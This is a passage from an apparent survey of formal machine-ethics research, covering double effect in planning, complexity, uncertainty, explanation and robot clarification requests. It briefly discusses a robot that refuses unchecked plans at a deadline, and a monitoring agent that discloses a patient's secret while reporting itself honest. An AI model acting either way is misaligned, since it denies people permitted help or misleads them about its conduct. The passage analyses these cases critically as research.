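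In the switch case, the agent's only action is to pull the lever. The tram advances at times 1 and 2 as an outside event. At time 1 it enters the track that the lever selects, and at time 2 it hits whoever is there, so the agent can divert it only by pulling the lever at time 0.

The program judges a plan by simulating altered versions of it, with some steps left out or some effects deleted. If leaving out one step makes a later one impossible, the program skips the later step too and continues with the rest.

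| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in it has a negative utility | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | No reachable state has a higher total utility | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | Every harm in the final state would remain whichever steps the agent skipped | No | No |
| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any harm in the final state | No | No |
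| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to a goal | Yes | No |
| Double effect | It meets the five conditions below | Yes | No |

The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids doing nothing in both cases, so it leaves the agent with no permissible plan. To satisfy double effect, a plan must satisfy the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles, have at least one good fact and no bad facts among its goals, and end in a state with total utility above zero.

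A harm is a means to a goal if deleting it from the effects of one or more of the plan's steps would stop the plan from achieving the goal. This extends the but-for test to causes that work in combination. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if the program deletes the light from only one step, so the program has to delete it from both. But always deleting every instance would also fail. If a robot presses a lamp's toggle switch twice, deleting one press changes the lamp's final state, but deleting both does not. The program therefore has to try every combination of deletions. Lindner and colleagues criticise Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition of means for overlooking such combinations.

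Their own definition has a gap because it deletes effects only from the agent's actions. In the switch case, the tram kills the man, and its movement is an outside event, so there is no effect to delete. His death therefore could not count as a means even if the rescue depended on it. In the footbridge case, the modellers made "dead on the track" a direct effect of the push. If the push instead only put the man on the track, and the tram then killed him and stopped, his death would no longer be a means under the definition. Deleting effects from outside events as well would only bring back the problem of closeness.

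### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

Under the definitions, a plan can fail even if each of its steps would pass alone. Suppose a care robot has to clean Mr Smith's drain. It pours in bleach to disinfect it and then an acid cleaner to remove the limescale. Either product is safe by itself, but together they release chlorine gas. The modeller gives each action a utility of 0, each cleaning result +1 and the poisoning of Mr Smith −5. The gas release is an outside event that occurs at time 2 if both products are in the drain.

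| Steps | Final state | Total | Do no harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach only | Disinfected | +1 | Passes | Passes |
| Acid only | Descaled | +1 | Passes | Passes |
| Bleach, then acid | Disinfected, descaled, Mr Smith poisoned | −3 | Fails | Fails |

The goal of each shorter plan, for double effect, is its own cleaning result. The full plan fails the do-no-harm principle because skipping either step would prevent the poisoning. It fails double effect only because its total is negative. If the modeller had rated the poisoning at −1, the total would be +1 and double effect would permit the plan, even though the robot could have avoided the harm by rinsing the drain between the steps.

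A robot that reassessed each step just before taking it would notice the danger only once the bleach was in the drain. It would then have to stop halfway, which matters little when cleaning a drain but a great deal in surgery.

A plan can also pass although one of its steps would fail if judged alone. Only harms in the final state count, so a robot may hurt somebody if it heals the injury before the plan ends. This correctly permits a surgeon's incision, but it also permits an hour of pointless pain. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true afterwards. The do-no-harm principle then forbids both the pointless pain and the surgery.

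### How long the check takes

Trying every combination of steps is slow because a plan with *n* steps has 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra step doubles the number. Lindner and colleagues prove how hard each principle is to check in the worst case.

- **Deontological: polynomial time.** The program looks up the utility of each action once, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the plan.
- **Do no harm, do no instrumental harm and double effect: co-NP-complete.** If a plan is impermissible, there is a short proof of it. For the do-no-harm principle, the proof names one harm and the steps to skip, and a program can verify it quickly. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works for every permissible plan, and all known methods can take exponential time.
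- **Utilitarian and Asimovian: PSPACE-complete.** The program needs only a moderate amount of memory but may again take exponential time. Computer scientists generally believe that these problems are harder still, because the program has to consider every plan the agent could have made, and a better plan may itself be exponentially long.

For the middle group, the proof turns a standard logic problem into a plan. The problem is whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables satisfies the formula. The plan has one step for each variable, and skipping that step makes the variable false. The agent can avoid the harm only if some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast check for harm would also solve the logic problem quickly.

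Double effect is easier to check than utilitarianism, since the program has to examine only altered versions of the plan in question. Adding the legal requirement of necessity would remove this advantage, because the program would have to search for other plans that do less harm.

Worst cases do not always arise in practice. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, tested the do-no-harm principle on a version of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. He added a cat that the player could kill and a train that crashed if a crate was on the line. In one puzzle, an ordinary planner took milliseconds to find a five-step solution that killed the cat. The harmless solution took 22 steps. A program that checked only plans that reached the goal found this solution in under a second and approved it because its final state contained no harm.

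Benninger then added a train crash at the start that the player could not prevent. The program now had to try all 4,194,304 combinations of the 22 steps to confirm that the player had not caused the crash. Two versions of the program took between 12 and 14 minutes, and three others had not finished after an hour. The trolley simulations described earlier, which involved a single act, took a second or two. The program could reject harmful plans much faster, thousands of them almost immediately, because doing nothing would have spared the cat.

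Another of Benninger's examples shows a problem with the definition itself. A crate is already on the railway line, and the player walks past it to push a different crate to its goal. The train then hits the first crate, as it would have done if the player had stayed still. But if the player had skipped the first step and carried out the others, it would by chance have pushed that crate off the line. The plan is therefore impermissible under the definition, although the player only allowed the crash. The result also depends on how the modeller writes the steps. If the second step is "move from this square to that one" instead of "move right", the player can't carry it out after skipping the first. The program then doesn't find the version that saves the crate, and it classifies the plan as permissible.

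### Harms and goods with probabilities

The planning definitions still assume that every action has a known result. Without this assumption, a harm may be a means in some outcomes and not in others. Suppose that in the loop case, where hitting the man on the side track would stop the trolley, the longer route also gives the driver a 0.8 probability of repairing the brakes. If the repair succeeds, nobody dies. If it fails, hitting the man is the means of saving the other five people.

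A rule that forbids the diversion if the harm is a means in any possible outcome would forbid it even when that outcome has a one-in-a-million chance. The rule could instead set a limit on the probability, but the principle does not supply one. A third approach is to ask whether the diversion would be worthwhile if the man were not there. It would, since the brakes would still save the five with a probability of 0.8, which suggests that the bystander is not relying on him. But the diversion would also pass this test if the brakes worked only once in a hundred times, even though the rescue would then depend almost entirely on the man.

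Uncertainty makes proportion unclear too. Suppose diverting the trolley is certain to kill one person, and the side track is worn. With a probability of 0.25, the track holds and the five survive. Otherwise the trolley derails and kills them as well. On average, the diversion saves 1.25 lives and kills one person, a net gain of 0.25 lives. This meets HERA's threshold of zero but not Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold of 0.5. The most likely outcome, however, is that the diversion adds a death and saves nobody, so a modeller who considered only that outcome would forbid it under either threshold. The Salmanticenses held that a more certain harm needs a graver reason, but they did not say how much graver.

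### Looking back from each outcome

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object to relying on expected utility alone. Under that measure, ten injuries are as bad as one death if, for example, an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100. The researchers build on hypothetical retrospection, philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure in which agents imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

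Their model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. To this they add several moral theories and a ranking of the theories, which can include ties. The program compares policies, each of which specifies what to do in every state at every time. For each course of events that a policy could produce, it generates an argument that the policy was right. An argument for another policy attacks this one, according to a given theory, if

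1. the other policy led to a better result, and
2. the other policy also had better prospects at the start.

The attack does not count if a higher-ranked theory prefers the attacked policy. A policy's non-acceptability is roughly the sum, over the theories, of the probability that it leads to an outcome open to such an attack. The program chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

For example, suppose a company must choose between making a beauty product and researching a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, someone can object that the research had better prospects and might have succeeded. If it chooses the research and the research fails, no one can make the same objection, because the beauty product never had better prospects.

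When the only theory is based on expected utility, this method always chooses the policies with the highest expected utility. No rival has better prospects than these policies, so nothing attacks them. Any policy with a lower expected utility has at least one possible result that is worse than some possible result of the best policy, so it is attacked. Retrospection therefore makes a difference only when several theories conflict, or when a theory evaluates prospects by something other than expected utility.

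Kolker and colleagues tested the method on Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In each ten-minute step without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying and Carla has a 10 per cent chance. A delivery arrives after 200 minutes. One theory considers only Hal's welfare, another only Carla's, and others restrict stealing.

| Theories and ranking | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
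|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on uncompensated stealing equal, Carla below | Steal and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

The dilemma can remain even when the score is zero. When Carla ranks above Hal, he waits and almost certainly dies, but the score is zero because the ranking rules out every objection made on his behalf. Under this ranking, any risk to Carla, however small, outweighs Hal's life, just as any harm to a human outweighs any loss of goods in the ONERA ranking of fields.

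Kolker and colleagues did not test double effect, but one could add a theory that absolutely forbids using harm as a means. In the loop case with the brakes, suppose this theory ranks equally with a utilitarian one. Diverting the trolley then scores 0.2, the probability that the man's death is a means, while doing nothing scores at least 1, so the program diverts the trolley. If the brakes never work, both options score 1 and neither is preferred. If the prohibition ranks above the utilitarian theory, the program does not divert the trolley even when the brakes are almost certain to work. The method therefore gives a precise answer about means, but the answer depends on how the theories are ranked.

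The researchers also let a robot pursue ordinary goals, with a limit on the total cost of a policy. Without this limit, a program managing a company's investments might give to charity until the company went bankrupt.

The insulin problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and each test took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

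### Vague descriptions of risk

Probabilities represent uncertainty about what will happen, but they do not help with a word like "severe", which has no sharp boundary even when all the facts are known. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

In one example, a competent patient refuses her medicine, and a care robot must choose whether to accept her decision, try again later or try again immediately. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10. The program converts the severity rating into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", and the mental condition rating into degrees of "good", "average" and "bad". One set of rules derives the risk of physical harm from these degrees, and another chooses an action based on that risk.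 Each rule has a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly experts believe the rule. When all of a rule's conditions must hold, the program multiplies the lowest degree among them by the certainty factor.

Dyoub and Lisi distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks the structure of the rules for faults such as gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicates. They do this by translating the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which rules can trigger which others. The patient rules passed this check. Validation compares the rules with a reference model based on expert judgement. Through this comparison, Dyoub and Lisi found that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, and they added the missing parts.

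They then ran two test cases on the corrected rules. In the first, "the illness is severe" is true to degree 0.9 and "the patient's mental condition is bad" is true to degree 0.8. The reference model requires "the risk is high" to be true to a degree above 0.7. The rules pass because they multiply the lower of the two degrees, 0.8, by 0.9, which gives 0.72.

In the second case, the program should conclude to a degree above 0.7 that the robot should try again later. It first derives a low risk to degree 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi report 0.64 as the final result, which is too low, but by their own method the second rule's certainty factor of 0.8 should reduce it further, to 0.51. No patient could pass this test through these two rules, because even if every input were true to degree 1, their certainty factors would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The fault is therefore in the certainty factors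 or the required threshold, not in the description of the patient.

Neither check shows that the rules are ethically sound. The dilemma arises because pressing the patient may violate her autonomy, but the rules cover only the physical risk of missing the medicine. They do not compare that risk with the harm of overriding a competent person's choice, so they do not test proportionality, although fuzzy degrees could supply inputs to such a test. The researchers have so far implemented only the risk calculation.

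### How many people and how far ahead

Longer plans and uncertain outcomes both require more calculation, so a machine with limited time may have to leave something out. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth, *b*, is the number of parties the agent represents plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead it simulates. If everyone affects everyone else, five people give a breadth of 5 + 10 = 15, and ten people give 10 + 45 = 55.

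Their example concerns a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctioning all three is better over two steps (−0.088 against −0.297) because it quickly limits the spread of extreme views. But the connector's resentment gradually reaches everyone, so over an unlimited period sanctioning all three is worse (−0.955 against −0.634). A program that plans only two steps ahead therefore makes the wrong choice. So does a program that treats the extremists and the connector as a single group, however far ahead it plans, because it cannot sanction the extremists alone. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the point and did not measure a real network.

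Kanwal and colleagues prove that simulating every represented party and influence at every step takes computation at least proportional to *b* × *H*, the breadth times the depth. They then assume that the total computation is αb + βbHᵖ, where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. If the available computation is fixed and large compared with αb, the greatest possible depth is proportional to b^(−1/p). Doubling the breadth therefore halves the depth if *p* is 1 and reduces it by about 30 per cent if *p* is 2. The algebra is sound, but the exact rate depends on the assumed formula.

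A finite agent must therefore make this trade-off if it simulates the future step by step and has already used its whole computing budget. A shortcut may let it avoid the trade-off. In the social network example, the equations are simple enough for a program to calculate the entire future by solving a system of equations, without simulating each step.

Kanwal and colleagues claim more broadly that ethical theories are different ways of allocating limited computing power. Utilitarians consider many people, contractualists examine a few people's objections in depth, and deontologists save effort by ruling out some actions in advance. The researchers call these descriptions caricatures and do not prove that the theories arose in this way. They also assume that all the theories approximate a single measure of welfare, which a defender of double effect would deny.

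Moral rules also do not always save effort. Checking a plan against a list of forbidden acts takes little time, but checking whether any harm in the plan is a means to its goal can require simulating millions of altered plans. A robot with limited time could refuse any plan it had not finished checking by a deadline. It would then reject some permissible plans, and in an emergency, refusing a plan could let people come to harm.

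## What formal definitions clear up between people and robots

A robot that refuses a plan usually has to explain why to someone who may dispute its reasons. Bonnemains and colleagues expect formal concepts to help remove ambiguities from that conversation. The drone dilemma can test this, because an operator who calls a decision "disproportionate" could be making any of several objections.

### One objection with three meanings

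Suppose the drone's agent applies the ONERA version of double effect with the each-for-one criterion, under which every harm must be proportional to at least one good. It reports that continuing the mission is acceptable and that shielding the civilians is not. The operator replies, "That would be disproportionate." The agent asks her to explain, and she could give any of three answers:

- "There is a less harmful way to do it. Launch the decoy first." She is applying a rule of necessity, which compares the decision with other options.
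- "You can't hurt people to protect a factory." She is applying the agent's own rule but rejects one of the facts it relies on, that harm to the civilians is proportional to the safety of the factory.
- "I'd accept it for the factory, but not to keep a drone in one piece." She accepts the comparison with the factory, but wants every good on the agent's list to be important enough to justify the harm. This is the one-for-each criterion.

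| What she means | What the agent has to change | New verdict on continuing |
|---|---|---|
| A different rule | Add the decoy as a third decision and check necessity | Still acceptable under double effect, but unnecessary if the decoy works at no cost to the mission |
| A different comparison | Remove the entry for the civilians and the factory | Unacceptable |
| A different criterion | Replace each-for-one with one-for-each | Unacceptable |

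The last two answers lead to the same verdict, so an agent that reported only the verdict would not show which objection it had understood. It could find out which one she meant by asking whether she would accept the harm if the factory's safety were the only benefit. She would say no if she rejects the comparison and yes if she only objects to counting the drone.

Formal definitions give "proportional" a fixed meaning, though only within one system, since the ONERA model counts harm equal to the good as proportional and HERA does not. They also let the agent trace its verdict to the rule the action failed. They can narrow a disagreement between a person and the agent to a single input, such as the comparison between the civilians and the factory.

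A system can provide some of these benefits without the others. HERA's proportionality condition has a fixed meaning, and the program can report that it failed. But the condition adds up utilities, so when the total is too low, the program can't single out one number as the cause, since raising any of the goods or reducing any of the harms could fix it. When each-for-one fails, the program can identify the harm that no good covers, which gives the operator something specific to dispute. It cannot determine whether a factory is worth the harm, because that is a question about values.

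### IMMANUEL

Lindner and colleagues built a robot called IMMANUEL to discuss moral dilemmas with people. It runs HERA, whose model checker returns a verdict and lists the conditions the action met or violated. The robot then picks a sentence pattern from a database and fills it in. When asked about lying to Mr Smith to make him exercise, it can answer that double effect forbids the lie because lying would "utilize a bad means".

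This answer identifies the condition that failed but not the means, so Mr Smith would have to work out that the problem is his false belief about the junkyard. The database also contains movements that make the robot look as if it is thinking. They may make the conversation more natural, but they don't show how the program reached its verdict.

IMMANUEL applies several principles, so it can also report when their verdicts conflict and ask a person what to do. Lindner and colleagues mention experiments in which talking to the robot seemed to help some people become aware of their own moral views, which is useful even if the person and the robot never agree.

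Naming the principle also matters when the robot is learning what people value. In the researchers' example, the robot can either bake a cake or kill three people, and at first it does not know that cakes are good or that deaths are bad. When it sees somebody praise a cake, its confidence that baking is permissible under double effect rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Under utilitarianism, its confidence stays at 0.5, because baking is permissible only if no other option is better, and the robot has not yet learned that killing is worse. Somebody who praised the cake and saw no change might think the robot had ignored the praise.

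### Sufficient and necessary reasons

IMMANUEL's stored sentences state which condition failed. A later extension of HERA computes which features of the situation led to the verdict. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, uses a trolley case with only one person on each track, where pulling the lever saves person 1 and kills person 2. Its main example is the do-no-harm principle, which forbids any action that causes a bad consequence. The principle permits refraining, because in HERA refraining causes nothing, and forbids pulling the lever.

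The program can give three kinds of reason for permitting the agent to refrain:

| Kind of reason | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A smallest set of features that guarantees the verdict | Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad |
| Necessary | A condition without which the verdict would be different | Refraining does not cause person 1's death |
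| Necessary part of a sufficient reason | A necessary condition that also appears in a sufficient reason | Refraining does not cause person 1's death |

The last kind adapts the philosopher J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes and tends to produce the shortest explanations. Here it leaves out person 2's survival, which a listener would find an odd thing to mention.

To find sufficient reasons, the program lists the combinations of features that would make the principle's logical formula true. It removes redundant features from each combination, then keeps the combinations that match the actual situation. For necessary reasons, it does the same with the negation of the formula. The reasons come from the same formula as the verdict, so nobody has to write separate explanations.

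A verdict can have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose pulling the lever would kill both people. Either death alone would be enough to forbid it, so neither is a necessary reason, and no sufficient reason contains a necessary one. The program can still cite each death as a sufficient reason.

The ONERA model likewise finds pushing the man off the footbridge unacceptable for two independent reasons. The modeller has classed the push as bad, and the man's death is a means of saving the five. If the robot gave only the first reason, an operator might successfully argue that a push is not bad in itself, then find that the verdict had not changed. A robot explaining its verdict should therefore say when an action independently violates several rules.

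Explanations can also take too long to compute. Lindner and Möllney report that their program explains the permission to refrain very quickly under the do-no-harm principle but needs several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer under double effect. This is because it lists every smallest sufficient combination, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. A drone with a missile approaching could not wait that long, but the program could still produce the explanation for a later review. Lindner and Möllney planned to use faster algorithms.

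A correct reason may also fail to help the listener. Someone who doesn't know the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death is a reason against pulling the lever, and the program does not model what its listener knows. Lindner and Möllney also cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. "Visiting you causes no harm" is true and would justify the visit under the do-no-harm principle, but the friend would expect the visitor to come because they care.

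Stocker's example concerns what moves somebody to act, whereas the program explains why an act is allowed. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose that a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, base its moral decisions on normative reasons. Such an agent's explanation could cite a reason that had guided its choice.

### Agents that justify their decisions

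The French research project ETHICAA, whose members included Catherine Tessier of the ONERA group, designed agents that explain themselves to other agents as well as to people. In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) argue that agents with different goals and ethics must be able to justify their decisions so that others can judge them.

One of their models takes an agent's beliefs and desires, identifies which actions are possible, desirable and moral, and then applies several ethical principles in order of preference. They illustrate it with a version of Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is and threatens to kill B if he does not cooperate. B's moral rules oppose lying and favour preventing murder, and he wants to avoid trouble with C.

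| B's option | Has some moral rule or desire in its favour | Breaks no moral rule | Satisfies double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B prefers double effect to the other two principles, and then prefers breaking no rule, so he refuses to answer. He can justify this by pointing to the table, but a listener may well ask why telling a killer where to find his victim satisfies double effect. The table doesn't show why, because it records each principle only as a yes or no. Boissier and colleagues list the four conditions of double effect in a footnote but don't apply them to the case. Presumably the good is B's own safety and the harm is A's death, in which case the verdict depends on how the principle treats a tie between two lives. B's justification would be much clearer if it included the conditions.

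In their Robin Hood program, Robin wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, but the program's advice is to give money to Paul. This follows from two facts, that Paul is poor and Robin is not, and a rule that generosity to the poor is moral. No available action is both moral and something Robin wants to do, and he ranks moral acts he doesn't want to do above acts he wants to do that aren't moral. Someone who disagrees with the advice can therefore look for the line responsible. If Paul were not poor, giving to him would no longer count as moral, and the advice would be to court Marian or steal from the rich.

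A third model represents facts, plans, desires, duties and values as arguments that can attack or support one another. The agent accepts a set of arguments that do not defeat each other and that together defeat every argument outside the set. In the example, a patient asks a monitoring agent to keep something from his physician. The agent's designers want it to keep the physician informed, and it has a duty to do so if the patient is endangering his health, which in this model includes eating sweets. The agent always values honesty, and it values privacy as long as the patient is not endangering his health.

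If the patient has eaten sweets, the agent informs the physician and does not promise to keep the secret. It justifies this by saying that it was designed to inform the physician, that doing so betrays the patient's privacy, and that also promising secrecy would be dishonest. It does not mention its duty to inform the physician, which a physician would probably have expected to hear first, because the argument based on that duty is not in the accepted set.

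If the patient has not eaten sweets, the agent finds three acceptable sets:

1. Promise secrecy and do not inform the physician.
2. Inform the physician and do not promise secrecy.
3. Do neither.

The model does not settle the choice, but it does rule out promising secrecy and then informing the physician. This is more informative than calling the case a "dilemma", because it shows which options are still in dispute.

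### Questions that imply willingness

The drone's agent identified the operator's objection by asking her a question, but questions can also mislead people about what a robot is prepared to do. People normally ask for a detail only if the answer will affect what they do next, so a robot that is told to punch Sean and asks which Sean seems willing to punch one of them. Even if it later refuses to punch the first Sean, it has not said that it would refuse to punch the second.

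Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with 58 people recruited online. Participants first watched a video in which a Pepper robot said that somebody's experiment was running on a computer in the laboratory. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Next, half watched a person ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and half watched the person ask it to knock the computer over. In both videos, the robot asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the one on the right. All participants then answered the same two questions again.

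Ratings rose more in the group that heard the request to knock over the computer, by about one standard deviation on each question. The Bayes factors were 331 for the robot's supposed opinion and 310 for the participants' own, so the data were over 300 times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. The robot's question seemed to affect what people thought was permissible, as well as what they believed the robot thought was permissible.

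Jackson and Williams acknowledge another explanation. Only one group heard a person ask for a computer to be knocked over, so the request itself could have changed the ratings. The study also measured only what people said about an action, so it did not show that anyone would behave differently.

A second experiment removed this difference between the groups. In Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, the robot checks every possible meaning of a request before it replies. What it does next depends on how many of them are permissible and feasible:

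- If none is, it explains why it cannot carry out any of them.
- If one is, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and does it.
- If several are, it asks the person to choose among those only.

For example, if someone says "Get the vase" and the robot is allowed to move a plastic vase but not a fragile one, it fetches the plastic one and explains that it cannot fetch the other. The robot could still fetch the wrong vase if the person meant a third one it has not seen, but it will have checked its action before taking it.

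Eighty people watched a video of a person alone in an office telling the robot Pepper to steal "the cash box". For one group, Pepper asked whether he meant the green box or the red one. For the other, it said it could not steal either box because stealing was forbidden. Both groups heard the same request, so only Pepper's reply can explain a difference between the groups.

| Difference when the robot refused | Bayes factor |
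|---|---|
| Participants thought the robot would consider the theft less permissible | 12,924 |
| Participants considered the robot's reply more appropriate | 7,691 |
| Participants considered the robot more intelligent | 798 |
| Participants themselves considered the theft less permissible | 18.7 |

The evidence is much stronger for what people believed about the robot than for their own moral views. Every group saw the robot reply, so asking which box may have made theft seem more acceptable, or refusing may have made it seem less so. The video of the robot's question ended before the robot could refuse, and a later refusal might have reduced the differences.

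The experiments show that the form of a reply can give a false impression even if the robot has precise moral rules and would never break them, though they did not test whether people could correctly explain why the robot had refused. In a workshop paper, Jackson and Williams (2019) argue more generally that phrasing can matter as much as the message.

A drone could use the same method to check each possible target before asking which one the operator meant. But the robot in the study only checks whether actions and their results are on a list of forbidden ones. To apply double effect, the drone would need a separate description of the harms, the goods and the causal links for every possible target.

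### From sentences to formulas

Before a program can check a request, it has to turn the spoken words into a formula. The software in the 2022 study, called DIARC, does this in four steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text.
2. A parser turns the text into a logical formula, using a dictionary that gives the grammar and meaning of each word.
3. A set of rules works out what the speaker is trying to do. "Can you get the ball?" has the form of a question but is normally a request.
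4. Another component works out which objects the speaker means. If it finds several likely candidates, the robot checks them all.

The method for avoiding misleading questions handles only ambiguity found in the last step. If an operator said "disproportionate" and the dictionary had only one entry for the word, the program would detect no ambiguity and would translate all three of her possible objections into the same formula.

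A mistake in an earlier step can be just as hard to notice. Suppose the operator says, "Attack only if the civilians are safe." This allows the drone to attack when they are safe and forbids it otherwise. If the parser misses the word "only", it produces the rule that the drone must attack if they are safe.

| What happens | Intended rule | Misread rule |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians safe, drone attacks | Obeyed | Obeyed |
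| Civilians safe, drone does not attack | Obeyed | Broken |
| Civilians in danger, drone attacks | Broken | Obeyed |
| Civilians in danger, drone does not attack | Obeyed | Obeyed |

Given the misread rule, a theorem prover could produce a valid proof that attacking the civilians complies with it when they are in danger. That proof could mislead people more than a vague answer would, because a proof gives them a reason to trust the result.

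Language models can translate sentences that a fixed dictionary does not cover, so people can speak to the robot more freely, but the translation still has to be right. A program that checked only for grammatical errors and contradictions would accept either rule in the table, because neither rule contains any.

DIARC can also run its steps in reverse to turn formulas into speech, so a robot could read its interpretation back to the operator. However, "If the civilians are safe, I will attack" sounds similar to what she said, and she might not notice the change. It would be safer to ask about a particular case: "The civilians are in danger. May I attack?" If she says no and the formula doesn't forbid the attack, the robot has mistranslated her instruction.

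Researchers can make similar mistakes when they write formulas by hand. In Lindner and Möllney, the printed definitions of "good" and "bad" both require a utility above zero. A program that used these definitions would still permit refraining and forbid pulling the lever, but it would explain that pulling is forbidden because it causes person 1 to survive and his survival is bad. A reader would notice the error from the explanation but not from the verdicts alone.

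### Words that people understand differently

Even when the translation is correct, a person may understand a symbol differently from how the program uses it. The program uses the symbol only according to its definition. The symbol's name is there for people, who bring their own understanding of the word.

In the model of the monitoring agent, for example, the agent violates "honesty" only if it both promises to keep the patient's secret and informs the physician. It can therefore inform the physician, say nothing to the patient, and correctly report that it has been honest. The patient asked for secrecy and heard no refusal, so he may believe his secret is safe and would probably call the agent's behavior dishonest.

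Boissier and colleagues define honesty more broadly elsewhere in the same work. There it also includes telling someone what one believes when that person believes something else, to avoid lying by omission. Under that definition, an agent that knew of the patient's false belief would have to correct it. Both definitions are precise enough for a program to apply, but a patient told only "I value honesty" would not know which one the agent used.

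The drone's description has the same problem. "Humans safe" means the missile does not hit the civilians near the shed. An operator who hears that the humans are safe may think they are out of danger altogether, although the launcher still works and could threaten them again.

Giving the full definition helps only if the person reads it carefully and understands the other words in it. Discussing cases in which the two meanings lead to different answers may be more effective. The patient could ask the agent, "If you had told my doctor, would you tell me?" An answer of "no" would show him that the agent's definition of honesty does not require it to tell him about such disclosures.

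## Context, values, priorities and social acceptance

A program cannot apply a definition of honesty or proportionality, however exact, until somebody fills it in. The formulas of Bonnemains and colleagues have no symbols for context, the agent's values and priorities, or social acceptance. All four affect the verdict through functions and relations that somebody fills in by hand.

| Parameter | Where it enters | A change that reverses a verdict |
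|---|---|---|
| Context | DecisionNature and the importance of each fact | Reporting someone to the authorities is neutral today but bad in 1945 |
| Agent's values | Positive and Negative | The drone's destruction no longer counts as a harm, so it may shield the civilians |
| Agent's priorities | The relations of preference and proportionality | Harm to the civilians is no longer proportional to the factory's safety, so continuing the mission becomes unacceptable |
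| Social acceptance | The same functions and relations, filled in with a society's opinions | A child's life counts for more than an old man's, so nobody may divert a trolley from him onto a child |

In the second row, under the original model, the drone may not shield the civilians because its destruction is both a harm and the means of saving them. An air force that built cheap drones as decoys might not count the loss of one as a harm. If Negative leaves out the drone's destruction, none of the remaining harms is a means to anything. The other two harms are still proportional to the civilians' safety, so the decision becomes acceptable, even though the missile has the same effects as before.

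In the last row, a bystander can save an elderly man by diverting a trolley onto a child. In the ONERA model, all lives count equally, so the child's death is proportional to the man's survival and the diversion passes. If the modeller instead uses the opinion of a society that values children's lives well above those of the old, the diversion fails.

Values and social acceptance enter the model through the same functions, and the model doesn't record whose opinion an entry represents. It defines a fact as positive if it benefits the agent. But a drone has no interests, so its "point of view" must be that of its designer, its owner or the society they had in mind.

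### Contexts that change the inputs

Context is the easiest of the four to add to a formal model. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues define a context specification as a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard formula φ is true in that context, and the function f then changes the program's moral inputs, such as its utilities.

The first example is a home where a program switches lights off to save electricity. Saving electricity has a utility of 1, and poor visibility has a utility of −10 in the evening and 0 at night. The program switches a light off if the utilities of the resulting state add up to more than zero. In the evening the total is 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night it is 1 + 0 = 1, so the light goes off, although the room becomes just as dark as it would in the evening.

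The guard "night" works only if everybody is asleep, because anyone reading at midnight would be unable to see the page. A fuller version of the smart home adds a context for people who are awake at night, in which being able to see is valuable again. The modeller could not have learned from the formalism that this context was missing.

The fuller version, JUNO, puts the HERA library inside an agent that repeats a cycle:

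1. It collects new information and draws conclusions from it.
2. It returns to a default set of moral inputs, so that no earlier context lingers.
3. It applies the changes for every context whose guard is true.
4. HERA works out which actions are permissible, and the agent carries out one of them.

Several contexts can apply at once, so Dennis and colleagues require any two that can occur together to agree on every value they both set. Suppose the night context sets the utility of seeing to 0 and a fire context sets it to 10. Fires can break out at night, so the two contexts are inconsistent, and the modeller might have to restrict the night context to nights without a fire. Dennis and colleagues leave conflicting contexts to future work.

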